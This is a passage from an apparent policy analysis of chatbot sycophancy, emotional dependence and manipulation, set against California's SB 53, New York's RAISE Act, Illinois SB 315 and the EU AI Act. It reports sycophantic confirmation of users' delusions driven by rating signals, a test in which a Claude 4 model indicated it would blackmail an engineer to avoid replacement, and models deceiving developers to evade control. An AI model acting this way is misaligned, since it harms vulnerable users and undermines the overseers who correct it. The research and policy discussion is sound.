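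The main weakness of these experiments is that every participant received either approval or disapproval, so they don't establish whether flattery leaves people worse off than no conversation at all. Some of the measured difference may come from the critical chatbot talking people out of their initial view. In the live chat, nobody outside the dispute had judged who was at fault, so some participants may have deserved the approval. The models have also changed since the experiments. OpenAI claims in *Helping people when they need it most* that GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default in August 2025, is less sycophantic than GPT-4o.

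### Emotional use of ChatGPT

Dependence takes longer to develop than flattery takes to affect an opinion, so OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed users over weeks and months. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 3 million conversations with automatic classifiers. Each classifier is a language model that answers a question about a conversation, such as whether the chatbot calls the user by a pet name. The team focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected a voice to encourage more emotional use.

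Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers for emotional signs. In the top tenth, the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. Over time, most users' rates stayed level or fell, while a small group's rose. In a survey with 4,076 responses, only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend, but those who did showed more emotional signs in their conversations. An average across all users would almost completely hide this group.

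The other half of the project was a randomised trial, described in detail in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They were randomly assigned to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with harmful consequences.

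Users of the engaging voice were less lonely, less dependent and less prone to problematic use than text users after the researchers adjusted for time spent. However, the engaging-voice users also talked for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4. If an engaging personality causes dependence by keeping people talking, adjusting for time removes that effect. Phang and colleagues report that the largest group among the heaviest tenth of users had the engaging voice and free choice of topic. The trial therefore doesn't settle whether engaging design is harmless, which matters for any rule against engagement techniques.

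Across all nine groups, participants who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and spending less time with other people than lighter users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's safety researchers responded by suggesting that ChatGPT prompt people to take a break during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The company acted on the suggestion only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

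### From rates to numbers of people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the company's estimates, from October of that year, of how many users show signs of serious trouble. To turn these percentages into people requires a user count. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, cite a 2025 report of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users. The number has probably grown since, but this one comes from the same year as the rates. The last column applies the rates to the 100 million users of the flattery example:

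| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Among 800 million users | Among 100 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 70,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 150,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 150,000 |

The rows overlap because one person can show several of these signs, so adding them would count some people more than once. The figures are also weekly. The yearly total would be much higher if the 560,000 people in the first row were mostly different each week than if they were largely the same.

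In the flattery example, the assistant confirmed a seriously false belief for 60,000 users after the update, 10,000 of them because of the update. OpenAI's figure of 70,000 isn't comparable to the 60,000 because it counts everyone who shows signs of a crisis, whether the chatbot encouraged a delusion or told them to see a doctor. It also includes people who would have been ill without the chatbot. To match the 10,000 extra cases in the example, the chatbot would have to be responsible for one in seven of the 70,000. The published rate doesn't show what the real share is.

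OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had by then cut responses that fell short of its guidelines in such conversations by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a further change, in which short notes carry warning signs from one conversation into the next. The company measured the benefit with internal tests on difficult cases and gave no new estimate of how many users are in trouble.

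### What the chatbot did in 1.5 million conversations

The study by Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, comes closer to the flattery example because it also examines the chatbot's side of the conversation. They used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. They looked for conversations that could leave users less in charge of their own lives by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their moral judgements, or taking over decisions that ought to express their own values.

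About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. This category covers confirming a user's delusions and presenting fabricated information as fact. Among conversations with moderate or severe potential, sycophantic agreement was the most common mechanism, and outright fabrication was rare. In one typical pattern, a user suspects that relatives or a government agency are watching her, the chatbot treats a technical glitch as confirmation, and she returns with a larger theory. At the measured rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily. Because this figure counts conversations, one person with a persistent delusion may account for dozens of cases.

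In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers saw signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief. Some of these people ended relationships, filed documents or confronted supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, users showed signs of regret after acting on the chatbot's advice or sending messages it had drafted. Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably lower bounds, because someone who suffers the consequences later may never return to the chat to mention them.

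About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. A company could therefore lower its overall rate by attracting more programmers, without making the product any safer for people asking about their relationships.

The study also supports OpenAI's explanation of what went wrong in April 2025. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted a false belief. The share was below average when users had acted against their values, which they often regretted. A company can learn from a thumbs-down about harm that the user has noticed, but a user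 who now believes in a conspiracy is likely to give a good rating to the chatbot that confirmed it.

Companies don't have to train chatbots directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Anthropic uses a preference model trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. To test it, researchers used Claude to write 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw a bad answer. They then had Claude write 32 replies to each and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring ones. The selected replies were neither much better nor much worse than the average reply. A more careful reward signal may therefore avoid encouraging the problem without doing much to correct it.

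### Errors in the classifiers

All these rates depend on automatic classifiers, and small errors can greatly distort counts of something rare. Suppose 2 in every 10,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 5 in every 10,000 other users. It would flag about 7 in 10,000 users overall, matching OpenAI's published rate of 0.07%, but the true rate would be less than a third of that, and most of the flagged users would show no such signs. OpenAI acknowledges that it must tolerate some false positives to find enough real cases, but it gives no error rate for these estimates.

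Sharma and colleagues checked their classifiers against human ratings and found that over 95% of the classifiers' ratings were within one level of the human's. The scale has only four levels, from none to severe, so rating a moderate case as severe still counts as a match. The results also showed some clear mistakes, such as when the classifier for users who treat the chatbot as a master flagged people who had ordered the chatbot to call *them* master. The researchers describe their results as a broad picture, not precise estimates.

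### Does heavy use cause distress?

Even a perfect classifier could only find distressed people who use a chatbot heavily. That pattern has at least three possible explanations: the chatbot may have made them worse, distress may have led them to use it more, or something else may have caused both. Suppose a man's marriage ends in the second week of the MIT trial. He becomes lonelier, sees fewer friends and spends his evenings talking to ChatGPT. At the end of the month he counts as a heavy user with bad outcomes, although the chatbot did not cause them and may have helped.

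Fang and colleagues controlled for participants' initial loneliness, but a later event, such as the end of a marriage, could still cause both heavy use and loneliness. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the topic, but participants decided how much to use it beyond the daily minimum, so the link between heavy use and loneliness is only a correlation. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the month, and the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

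Trends over time are just as hard to interpret. In the rated Claude conversations, potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic had released two new models shortly before, but the increase continued gradually over several months, and the new models alone should have caused a more sudden change. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the people who rate conversations may have changed. Sharma and colleagues ruled out the explanation that people had merely moved on to riskier subjects, because the rates also rose within those subjects.

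A company can do better by giving an old and a new version of its model to randomly chosen users and counting cases in each group. Both groups will contain about the same share of failing marriages and untreated illnesses, and the classifier will make similar mistakes in both. If the groups are large enough, the difference between them shows how many extra cases the new version causes. In the flattery example, where the rate rises from 5 to 6 in 10,000, the company would need about 860,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual level of statistical significance. A trial the size of MIT's would have no realistic chance of detecting it, nor would a small A/B test before launch, even one that measured the right thing.

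One ethical objection to such a test is that, as Phang and colleagues argue, people should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional well-being, especially one that looks for harm. But companies already compare versions of their models on users to see which one people prefer, so counting harmful effects in those comparisons would not expose anyone to a new risk. It would raise a privacy question, because a person or a program would have to classify the conversations. The count would not identify the users whom the new version had harmed, so it would help a regulator more than a user suing over her own injury.

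### Who can check the figures

The companies hold the conversation data, and their staff led both large analyses. Academics from MIT worked with OpenAI, and two of the Anthropic study's four authors have outside affiliations, but nobody could repeat either analysis on the same data without the company's cooperation. The companies also decide what to measure and when to publish it.

Outside researchers can check how a model behaves. Cheng and colleagues sent the same prompts to 11 models and compared the answers, and others can repeat that with each new release. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published the instructions for their classifiers, so researchers can check them for odd definitions and test them on conversations that volunteers provide. They can also recruit people for their own trials. But researchers can't tell from any of this how often real users receive harmful answers, or whether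 such answers became more common after a particular update, because volunteers may differ from the people most at risk.

Companies have good reasons not to publish the conversations themselves, which include accounts of abuse and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on automatic analysis partly to keep staff from reading them. Protecting privacy can also mean losing evidence. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude.ai conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues had to study the trend through rated conversations, which the company keeps longer but which may over-represent problems. Someone investigating an update a year later may find that the ordinary conversations from before and after it no longer exist.

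## California's SB 53 and the frontier laws modelled on it

Only the companies can see how often their models mislead users in practice, so lawmakers might reasonably require them to look for such harm and publish what they find. California already requires roughly this for catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since adopted much of its wording. SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to plan for "catastrophic risk", and most of its duties depend on how it defines that term.

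### The definition of catastrophic risk

A risk counts as catastrophic only if it meets all of these conditions:

- *Foreseeability.* The risk is foreseeable and material.
- *A frontier model.* It comes from a developer's work on, storage of, use of or release of a model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total.
- *Material contribution.* What the developer does with the model will contribute materially to the harm, though it need not be the only cause.
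- *Severe harm.* More than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property worth more than $1 billion is damaged or lost.
- *A single incident.* All of this harm arises from one incident.
- *Listed conduct.* In that incident, the model does one of three things. It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Or, without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it evades the control of its developer or user.

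The act excludes some risks even if they meet every condition. These include risks from information that people can already find in much the same form outside general-purpose AI models, and risks from lawful activity by the federal government. The act also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

SB 53 counts damage to intangible property as property damage, but not a fall in the value of equity, such as company shares. A false rumour spread through a popular assistant could wipe a billion dollars off a company's market value in an afternoon. The act therefore excludes perhaps the quickest way for persuasion to do damage on this scale.

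### The two examples under SB 53

Suppose that the assistants in the ballot and flattery examples both run on frontier models. A popular assistant need not: GPT-4o, for instance, was probably below the compute threshold. The rest of the definition applies to the two examples as follows:

| Condition | Ballot example | Flattery example |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable and material risk | Probably met if the company tests for slant | Probably met once the company's data show the rise |
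| Material contribution | Met for the result of the vote, but not for any harm the act counts | Probably met |
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Not met | Met if 51 of the 10,000 extra people suffer serious injury |
| Single incident | Probably not met | Probably not met |
| Listed conduct | Not met | Not met |
| Exclusion for public information | Probably applies | May apply |

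The ballot example injures nobody, and a vote is hard to describe as property, even intangible property. The result could still lead to deaths. Suppose the measure would have paid for repairs to a dam, and after it fails the dam bursts and kills 60 people. Even if a court accepted that the assistant contributed to more than 50 deaths by way of millions of voters' own decisions, it would find that the assistant had only answered questions, which is not among the listed kinds of conduct.

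In the flattery example, the required number of injuries is quite plausible. About one in 200 of the extra people confirmed in a seriously false belief would have to come to serious harm, for instance by stopping a medicine they need. The property figure is much less plausible, because losses would have to average more than $100,000 per person across the whole group.

Causation is also easier to show under SB 53 than in a lawsuit. An individual who sues can show only a one-in-six chance that the update caused her false belief. SB 53 concerns the risk of future harm, so a developer who expects an update to cause 100 serious injuries doesn't need to know who will be injured.

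But flattery isn't on the act's list of conduct either. Telling someone that he can safely stop his medicine is not assault, extortion or theft, and it can be murder only with something close to an intention to kill. A human whose reckless advice caused a death might be guilty of manslaughter, but the act does not list that crime.

The exclusion for public information is harder to apply. Every fact in the assistant's answers about the ballot measure probably appears in a newspaper or voter guide, so the company could argue that the model added nothing. A critic might reply that the risk comes from the selection of facts, which no other source reproduces. In the flattery example, claims that a given medicine is unnecessary are easy to find online, and the exclusion covers information whether or not it is true. But a user would not find a website confirming that she, with her particular symptoms,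 is right to stop taking her medicine.

### The single-incident problem

SB 53 doesn't define "incident". The release of a pathogen or an attack on a power grid is a single incident in ordinary language, however many people it hurts, whereas ten thousand private conversations over several months look more like separate incidents.

The company's reading, that the update is not itself the incident, is more natural, because the harm must arise from an incident "involving a frontier model doing" one of the listed things, and it is the company that releases an update. A regulator could still argue that the update is the incident, since the company released it once and it reached everybody within days. SB 53 gives some support to generous readings like this one, because it directs courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes.

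SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener, supports the same reading. Newsom vetoed it in 2024. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the bill for legislators, it covered damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure "either in a single incident or over multiple related incidents". Legislators therefore had wording for adding incidents together and did not use it in SB 53. This is only modest evidence of what they intended, because SB 1047 applied the phrase only to cyberattacks and never became law.

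The number of users therefore makes little difference under SB 53. Suppose that an assistant's advice seriously injures one user in a million. With a million users, it causes one incident with one injury. With 100 million, it causes 100 incidents with one injury each, and none of them is closer to the threshold of more than 50 people.

### Would lower thresholds help?

Critics of a law that starts at 50 casualties or a billion dollars might naturally ask for smaller numbers. But even if the threshold were one injury or one dollar, the ballot example would remain outside the definition, because it involves no injury and no lost dollar. Changing any other single condition would not bring it in either:

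| Change to the definition | Ballot example | Flattery example |
|---|---|---|
| One death, serious injury or lost dollar is enough | Outside | Outside |
| Harm from related incidents counts together | Outside | Outside |
| The listed conduct includes manipulation and flattery | Outside | Outside |
| Wider conduct, and one serious injury is enough | Outside | Inside |
| Wider conduct, and related incidents count together | Outside | Inside if more than 50 people suffer serious injury |
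| Wider conduct, related incidents count together, and harm to an election counts | Possibly inside | Inside if more than 50 people suffer serious injury |

To cover the flattery example, legislators would only have to add flattery to the list of conduct and either lower the threshold or let related incidents count together. If one injury were enough, it would no longer matter that the injuries happened in separate conversations.

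To cover the ballot example, the law would have to recognise a new kind of harm and a new kind of conduct, and include a way to count many conversations together. Even then, the company could argue that true but one-sided answers are not manipulation, a point philosophers dispute, and that voters could have found the same information elsewhere.

### How persuasion can still count

SB 53 covers persuasion if it is a means to one of the listed acts. Theft by false pretence, which is getting someone to hand over property by lying, consists almost entirely of persuasion. If an unsupervised AI agent impersonates a chief executive and persuades a bank's staff to transfer $1.2 billion to the wrong account, that single incident involves a listed crime and a large enough loss.

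Small changes to the case could take it outside the act. If the agent took $1,200 from each of a million savers, the total loss would be the same, but the company could argue that there were a million incidents rather than one. If a human fraudster supervised the agent throughout, the theft would fall outside the definition, which covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight. The fraudster would still be criminally liable, but SB 53 would not have required the developer to plan for such a theft.

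Extortion is also on the list. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes a test in which researchers told a Claude 4 model that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model indicated that it would blackmail him. Threatening one engineer would fall far below the thresholds, but an unsupervised agent that extorted more than a billion dollars from a company would meet them.

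A model could also use persuasion to evade control, for example by convincing an employee to give it unauthorised access to a system. SB 53's only rule directly about deception by a model covers this kind of situation. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" if a model deceives them to subvert their controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. They must report it even if nobody was harmed. But the rule applies only when the model deceives its developer, so an assistant that deceived ten million users would not trigger it.

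### What developers have to do

The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must publish a frontier AI framework that explains how it decides which capabilities are dangerous, tests for them, reduces the risks, uses outside evaluators and responds to incidents. It must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days.

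When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of risks from using its models internally. Smaller frontier developers publish only basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses.

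All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, which is at most 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

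SB 53 does not limit how dangerous a model may be. The Assembly committee called the bill "very light-touch" and said it sets no particular standards and only requires developers to disclose whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

If SB 53 covered manipulation, the company in the ballot example would have to publish how it tests for slant and what it found. It might measure how far users' opinions move after they ask about a ballot measure, and treat any shift above a set threshold as dangerous. It could set a high threshold and release the model anyway. But outsiders could see the threshold and criticise it, and the company could not make materially misleading statements about the results unless it made them reasonably and in good faith.

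Such a law might have helped with OpenAI's April 2025 update, because the company had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and would have had to explain how it assessed the problem. But the law might not have covered the update. Each company's framework defines when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report, and OpenAI could have decided that a routine update did not qualify.

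Employees would also gain whistleblower protection. SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff who work on critical safety risks if they tell the attorney general about a serious danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. At present, a slant in the assistant's answers is neither, so SB 53 would not protect an employee who reported one. California's general whistleblower law protects people who report violations of other laws, but a slant may not violate any.

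A company can voluntarily include commitments about manipulation in its framework, but SB 53 probably wouldn't make it keep them. The act defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, so a chapter on other risks is arguably not part of the framework that the company must follow. Other laws might still apply to a broken commitment, because SB 53 leaves duties under existing law intact. The act overrides city and county rules only where they concern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Manipulation mostly falls outside that term, so the act leaves room for local rules about it.

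### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, before California finished work on SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version in December 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's law firm briefing, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In March 2026, she signed amendments that replaced that threshold with California's definition.

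As amended, New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same threshold as SB 53, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and the same single-incident rule, listed conduct and exclusions. The amendment halved New York's casualty figure but brought neither example closer to being covered.

The remaining differences are mostly about enforcement. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after they determine, or have good reason to believe, that one has occurred. Large developers must file a statement that identifies their owners, renew it every two years, and share the cost of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The act gives individuals no right to sue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million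 for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to the other two. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, and LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315*, describes these audits as annual. California's legislators had removed a similar requirement from SB 53. Audits could make companies' risk assessments more credible, but an auditor checking a company's catastrophe plans has no particular reason to examine how its assistant answers questions about a ballot measure.

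The RAISE Act's amended version and SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. Capitol News Illinois (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states have about 20% of the country's population but about 40% of its AI market. If that share makes their rules a de facto national standard, the narrow definition will be part of that standard.

### The Great American AI Act and federal preemption

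The draft Great American AI Act raises the possibility that Congress could replace these state laws with a single national one. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it. Even without preemption, California and New York can both accept a federal incident-reporting system in place of their own if it is at least as strict and is aimed at catastrophic risk. Developers who use that option in New York must still send copies of their reports to the state.

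For mass persuasion, the scope of any preemption clause could matter more than the federal definition of catastrophe. If Congress overrode only state laws on catastrophic risk, the two examples would lose no coverage, because those laws don't apply to them. A clause that overrode all state regulation of AI models could also remove state rules on chatbots and companions, and perhaps limit how state consumer law applies to these products. Users could then have less protection against manipulation, even if the federal bill copied California's definition.

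### Why lawmakers kept to catastrophe

The drafters knew about the risk of manipulation. In June 2024, the Assembly committee began its analysis of SB 1047 with an open letter from current and former employees of AI companies. The letter listed "manipulation and misinformation" among the serious risks, along with deeper inequality and a loss of control that might lead to human extinction. But the committee quoted only the words about loss of control in its summary of what the bill would achieve.

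SB 1047's definition of "critical harm" was in some ways broader than SB 53's. Besides weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous crimes, it covered "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. A regulator might have argued that this included an update that made a model flatter its users and led to dozens of deaths, although probably not a slanted answer about a ballot measure. This vague category would also have worried companies more than one that only required a report, because SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

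When Newsom vetoed the bill, he objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and he said that regulation should rest on empirical evidence. He then asked a group of experts for a report, which recommended that policymakers focus on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines.

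The committee's analysis of SB 53 discusses persuasion at some length before turning to cyberattacks and biological weapons. It cites research that found chatbots more persuasive than humans, particularly when they had personal information. It warns that, as people grow close to flattering chatbots, "large swaths of the population could be highly susceptible" to the messages of a few powerful actors. It also quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who fears that people's beliefs might come to depend almost entirely on which AI systems they use most.

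The committee no longer mentioned persuasion when it explained the bill's scope. It defended the list of conduct by saying that each item once required expert knowledge. For example, a search engine might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model could guide them in making a new one. The committee did not explicitly say why persuasion failed this test.

Weak evidence cannot be the whole explanation, because the committee described both widespread social harm from malicious actors and loss of control as less established risks, yet only loss of control made it into the definition. Severity probably made the difference. *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (May 2025), a background paper from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the risks of frontier models as "speculative and remote" for the moment but potentially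 catastrophic or even existential. Mass persuasion was nearly the opposite case in 2025, since researchers had measured real effects on individuals but nobody had shown that these added up to a disaster.

Legislators also had political reasons to keep the bill narrow. To meet opponents' concerns, they removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and added the exclusions for public information and lost equity value. Adding a duty about manipulation would have worked against these concessions and invited objections about free speech.

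Manipulation is also harder to define than deaths, dollar losses and named crimes. Hochul made a related complaint about New York's bill, writing in a memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

Critics can reply that persuasion passes the committee's test. Persuading a stranger also used to require an expert, who could talk to only one person at a time. In the later British experiments, AI models outperformed elite debaters, and one assistant can hold millions of conversations at once. This reply is only partly convincing for the ballot example, because a voter could find the same arguments with a search engine, the effect of one conversation mostly fades within months, and nobody knows how often deployed assistants push users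 in one direction. The reply is stronger for flattery, because a search engine does not tell a user, over many messages, that her false belief is correct. Legislators also had a real example of flattery, since OpenAI had withdrawn its flattering update more than four months before the committee wrote its analysis.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wanted the bill to focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. They told the committee that small companies can develop influential and risky models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Their point applies especially well to persuasion, because small models can be persuasive too. Adding manipulation to SB 53 would not extend the law to those models, even if they had millions of users.

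The EU chose a broader definition, because its category of systemic risk includes harm to society. California's act has no built-in process for broadening its definition of catastrophic risk. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise legislators every year on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but that review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's new office can recommend changes to any part of the state's act in annual reports that begin in 2028, but legislators would have to adopt them.

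## Harmful manipulation in the EU AI Act and its code of practice

Two articles of the EU AI Act cover some manipulation that falls far short of a catastrophe. Article 5 bans certain manipulative and exploitative uses of AI. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A code of practice explains how to do this, and developers who sign it must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires very popular online services to examine their effects on elections and on users' mental health.

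### The ban in Article 5

Article 5 has applied since February 2025. Its first paragraph bans a manipulative AI system only if all of these conditions hold:

- *Technique.* The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
- *Distortion.* The technique materially distorts people's behaviour, or aims to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
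- *Decision.* Someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- *Significant harm.* The decision causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Like the first, it requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique.

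The European Commission, the EU's executive, issued guidelines on these bans in February 2025. The guidelines, which do not bind the courts, exempt lawful persuasion, described as open about its aims and based on relevant and accurate information. They cover physical, psychological and financial harm.

| Condition of the first ban | Ballot example | Flattery example |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Doubtful, because the answers are true | Arguable |
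| Impaired ability to make an informed decision | Arguable, because users don't know what the answers leave out | Probably met |
| A different decision | Met for the 200,000 who switched | Met for users who stop a medicine because of the assistant |
| Significant harm | Not met | Met if someone becomes seriously ill |

The ballot example fails mainly because it lacks a clear harm. The voters who switched sides haven't lost their health or any money. A lawyer would have a stronger case if the measure would have paid benefits to an identifiable group, whose members are now poorer because it failed. But a lawful vote caused that loss, and a court would probably hesitate to blame the assistant for it.

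The word "purposefully" makes the first ban hard to apply to the flattery example, because OpenAI did not set out to flatter anyone in April 2025. However, the guidelines accept that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it, for instance by learning to please the people who rate its answers. That is close to what went wrong with the thumbs-up signal. If the user has a psychotic illness, the second ban might apply instead, and the question would then be whether the assistant had exploited her illness.

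The number of users makes little difference to either ban, because serious harm to one person is enough, but it could affect whether harm was "reasonably likely". If an assistant wrongly confirms a belief that leads 1 user in 10,000 to stop taking her medicine, harm to any particular user is very unlikely, but harm to at least one of 100 million users is almost certain. The article does not specify which of these two likelihoods a court should consider.

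The maximum fine for manipulation is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, the same maximum that The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives for breaking the newest ban in Article 5. The Commission's AI Office supervises assistants whose maker also built the underlying model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. National authorities supervise most other AI products, such as a companion app that runs on another company's model.

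### Systemic risk

Like SB 53, Article 55 imposes duties before anyone is harmed, but it covers a much broader range of risks. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and be able to spread at scale. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". This last phrase can cover the kind of harm in the ballot example, which California's definition does not.

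The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. By the estimate Hackenburg and colleagues used, GPT-4o falls between the two thresholds. Their small but persuasive Llama model is below both.

Developers above the threshold must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) gives the details. Independent experts drafted its Safety and Security chapter for the Commission, which published the code in July 2025.

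Under the Act's definition, a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. A developer might argue that manipulation does not meet this requirement, because larger commercial models were not reliably more persuasive than smaller ones in the British experiments. The code largely settles the question for companies that sign it, because it lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks, alongside weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks and loss of control. But the code also says that doubts about the list should be resolved in light of the Act's definition, so a developer could raise the argument again.

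### What counts as harmful manipulation

The code describes the risk as one of "enabling the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". "Enabling" covers what a model makes possible, so the company in the ballot example would have to consider how someone could use its model to slant answers, even if it had no wish to do so itself. "Behaviour or beliefs" is wider than Article 5, which requires a changed decision.

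"Strategic distortion" is harder to apply because the code does not define it. The phrase fits a campaign that instructs a chatbot to win votes. It fits less well if an unrequested slant emerged from training, and even less well if a chatbot flatters users in ways that push each of them in a different direction. A company could argue that neither case is strategic. The AI Office could reply that the code lists a model's own tendency to manipulate or deceive as a source of risk, and that signatories are meant to interpret the code's terms in light of the purpose of those terms.

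The distortion must work by "targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". The code gives no minimum size for a large population, but ten million voters would surely qualify. The reference to decision-makers covers cases in which a model influences only a few people, such as the ministers deciding whether to go to war.

The means are "persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting". Since persuasion is listed separately from deception, true statements can count. That removes the main obstacle to covering the ballot example, although one can still dispute whether honest persuasion distorts anything. The code's glossary defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. The definition requires no intention, so it could cover sycophancy, but it would not cover an occasional mistake.

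The code adds that the risk includes significantly better capabilities for such influence, "particularly through multi-turn interactions" (exchanges of several messages between user and model) and where people are unaware of the influence or cannot reasonably detect it. Because of the word "particularly", neither feature is required. A chatbot that openly argues for one side in a single message can still fall within the definition, and a label on a campaign's assistant reduces the concern without removing it. The experiments on political persuasion give only mixed support to the code's emphasis on conversation.

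The definition also mentions that such capabilities could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights. It doesn't require deaths, lost property, a single incident or proof that an election turned out differently. A signatory would clearly have to assess influence like that in the ballot example. Whether it must also assess the flattery example under this heading depends on how strictly one reads "strategic". SB 53 is nearly the reverse, since legislators could extend it to flattery far more easily than to the ballot example.

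### Risk that rises with capability and reach

Appendix 1.2.2 of the code lists six "contributing characteristics" that help a developer judge whether a risk is systemic. A risk need not have all six. Applied to the two examples, they give these results:

| Characteristic | Ballot example | Flattery example |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with the model's capabilities | Partly, though post-training can matter more than size | Doubtful, since OpenAI claims that GPT-5 flatters less than GPT-4o |
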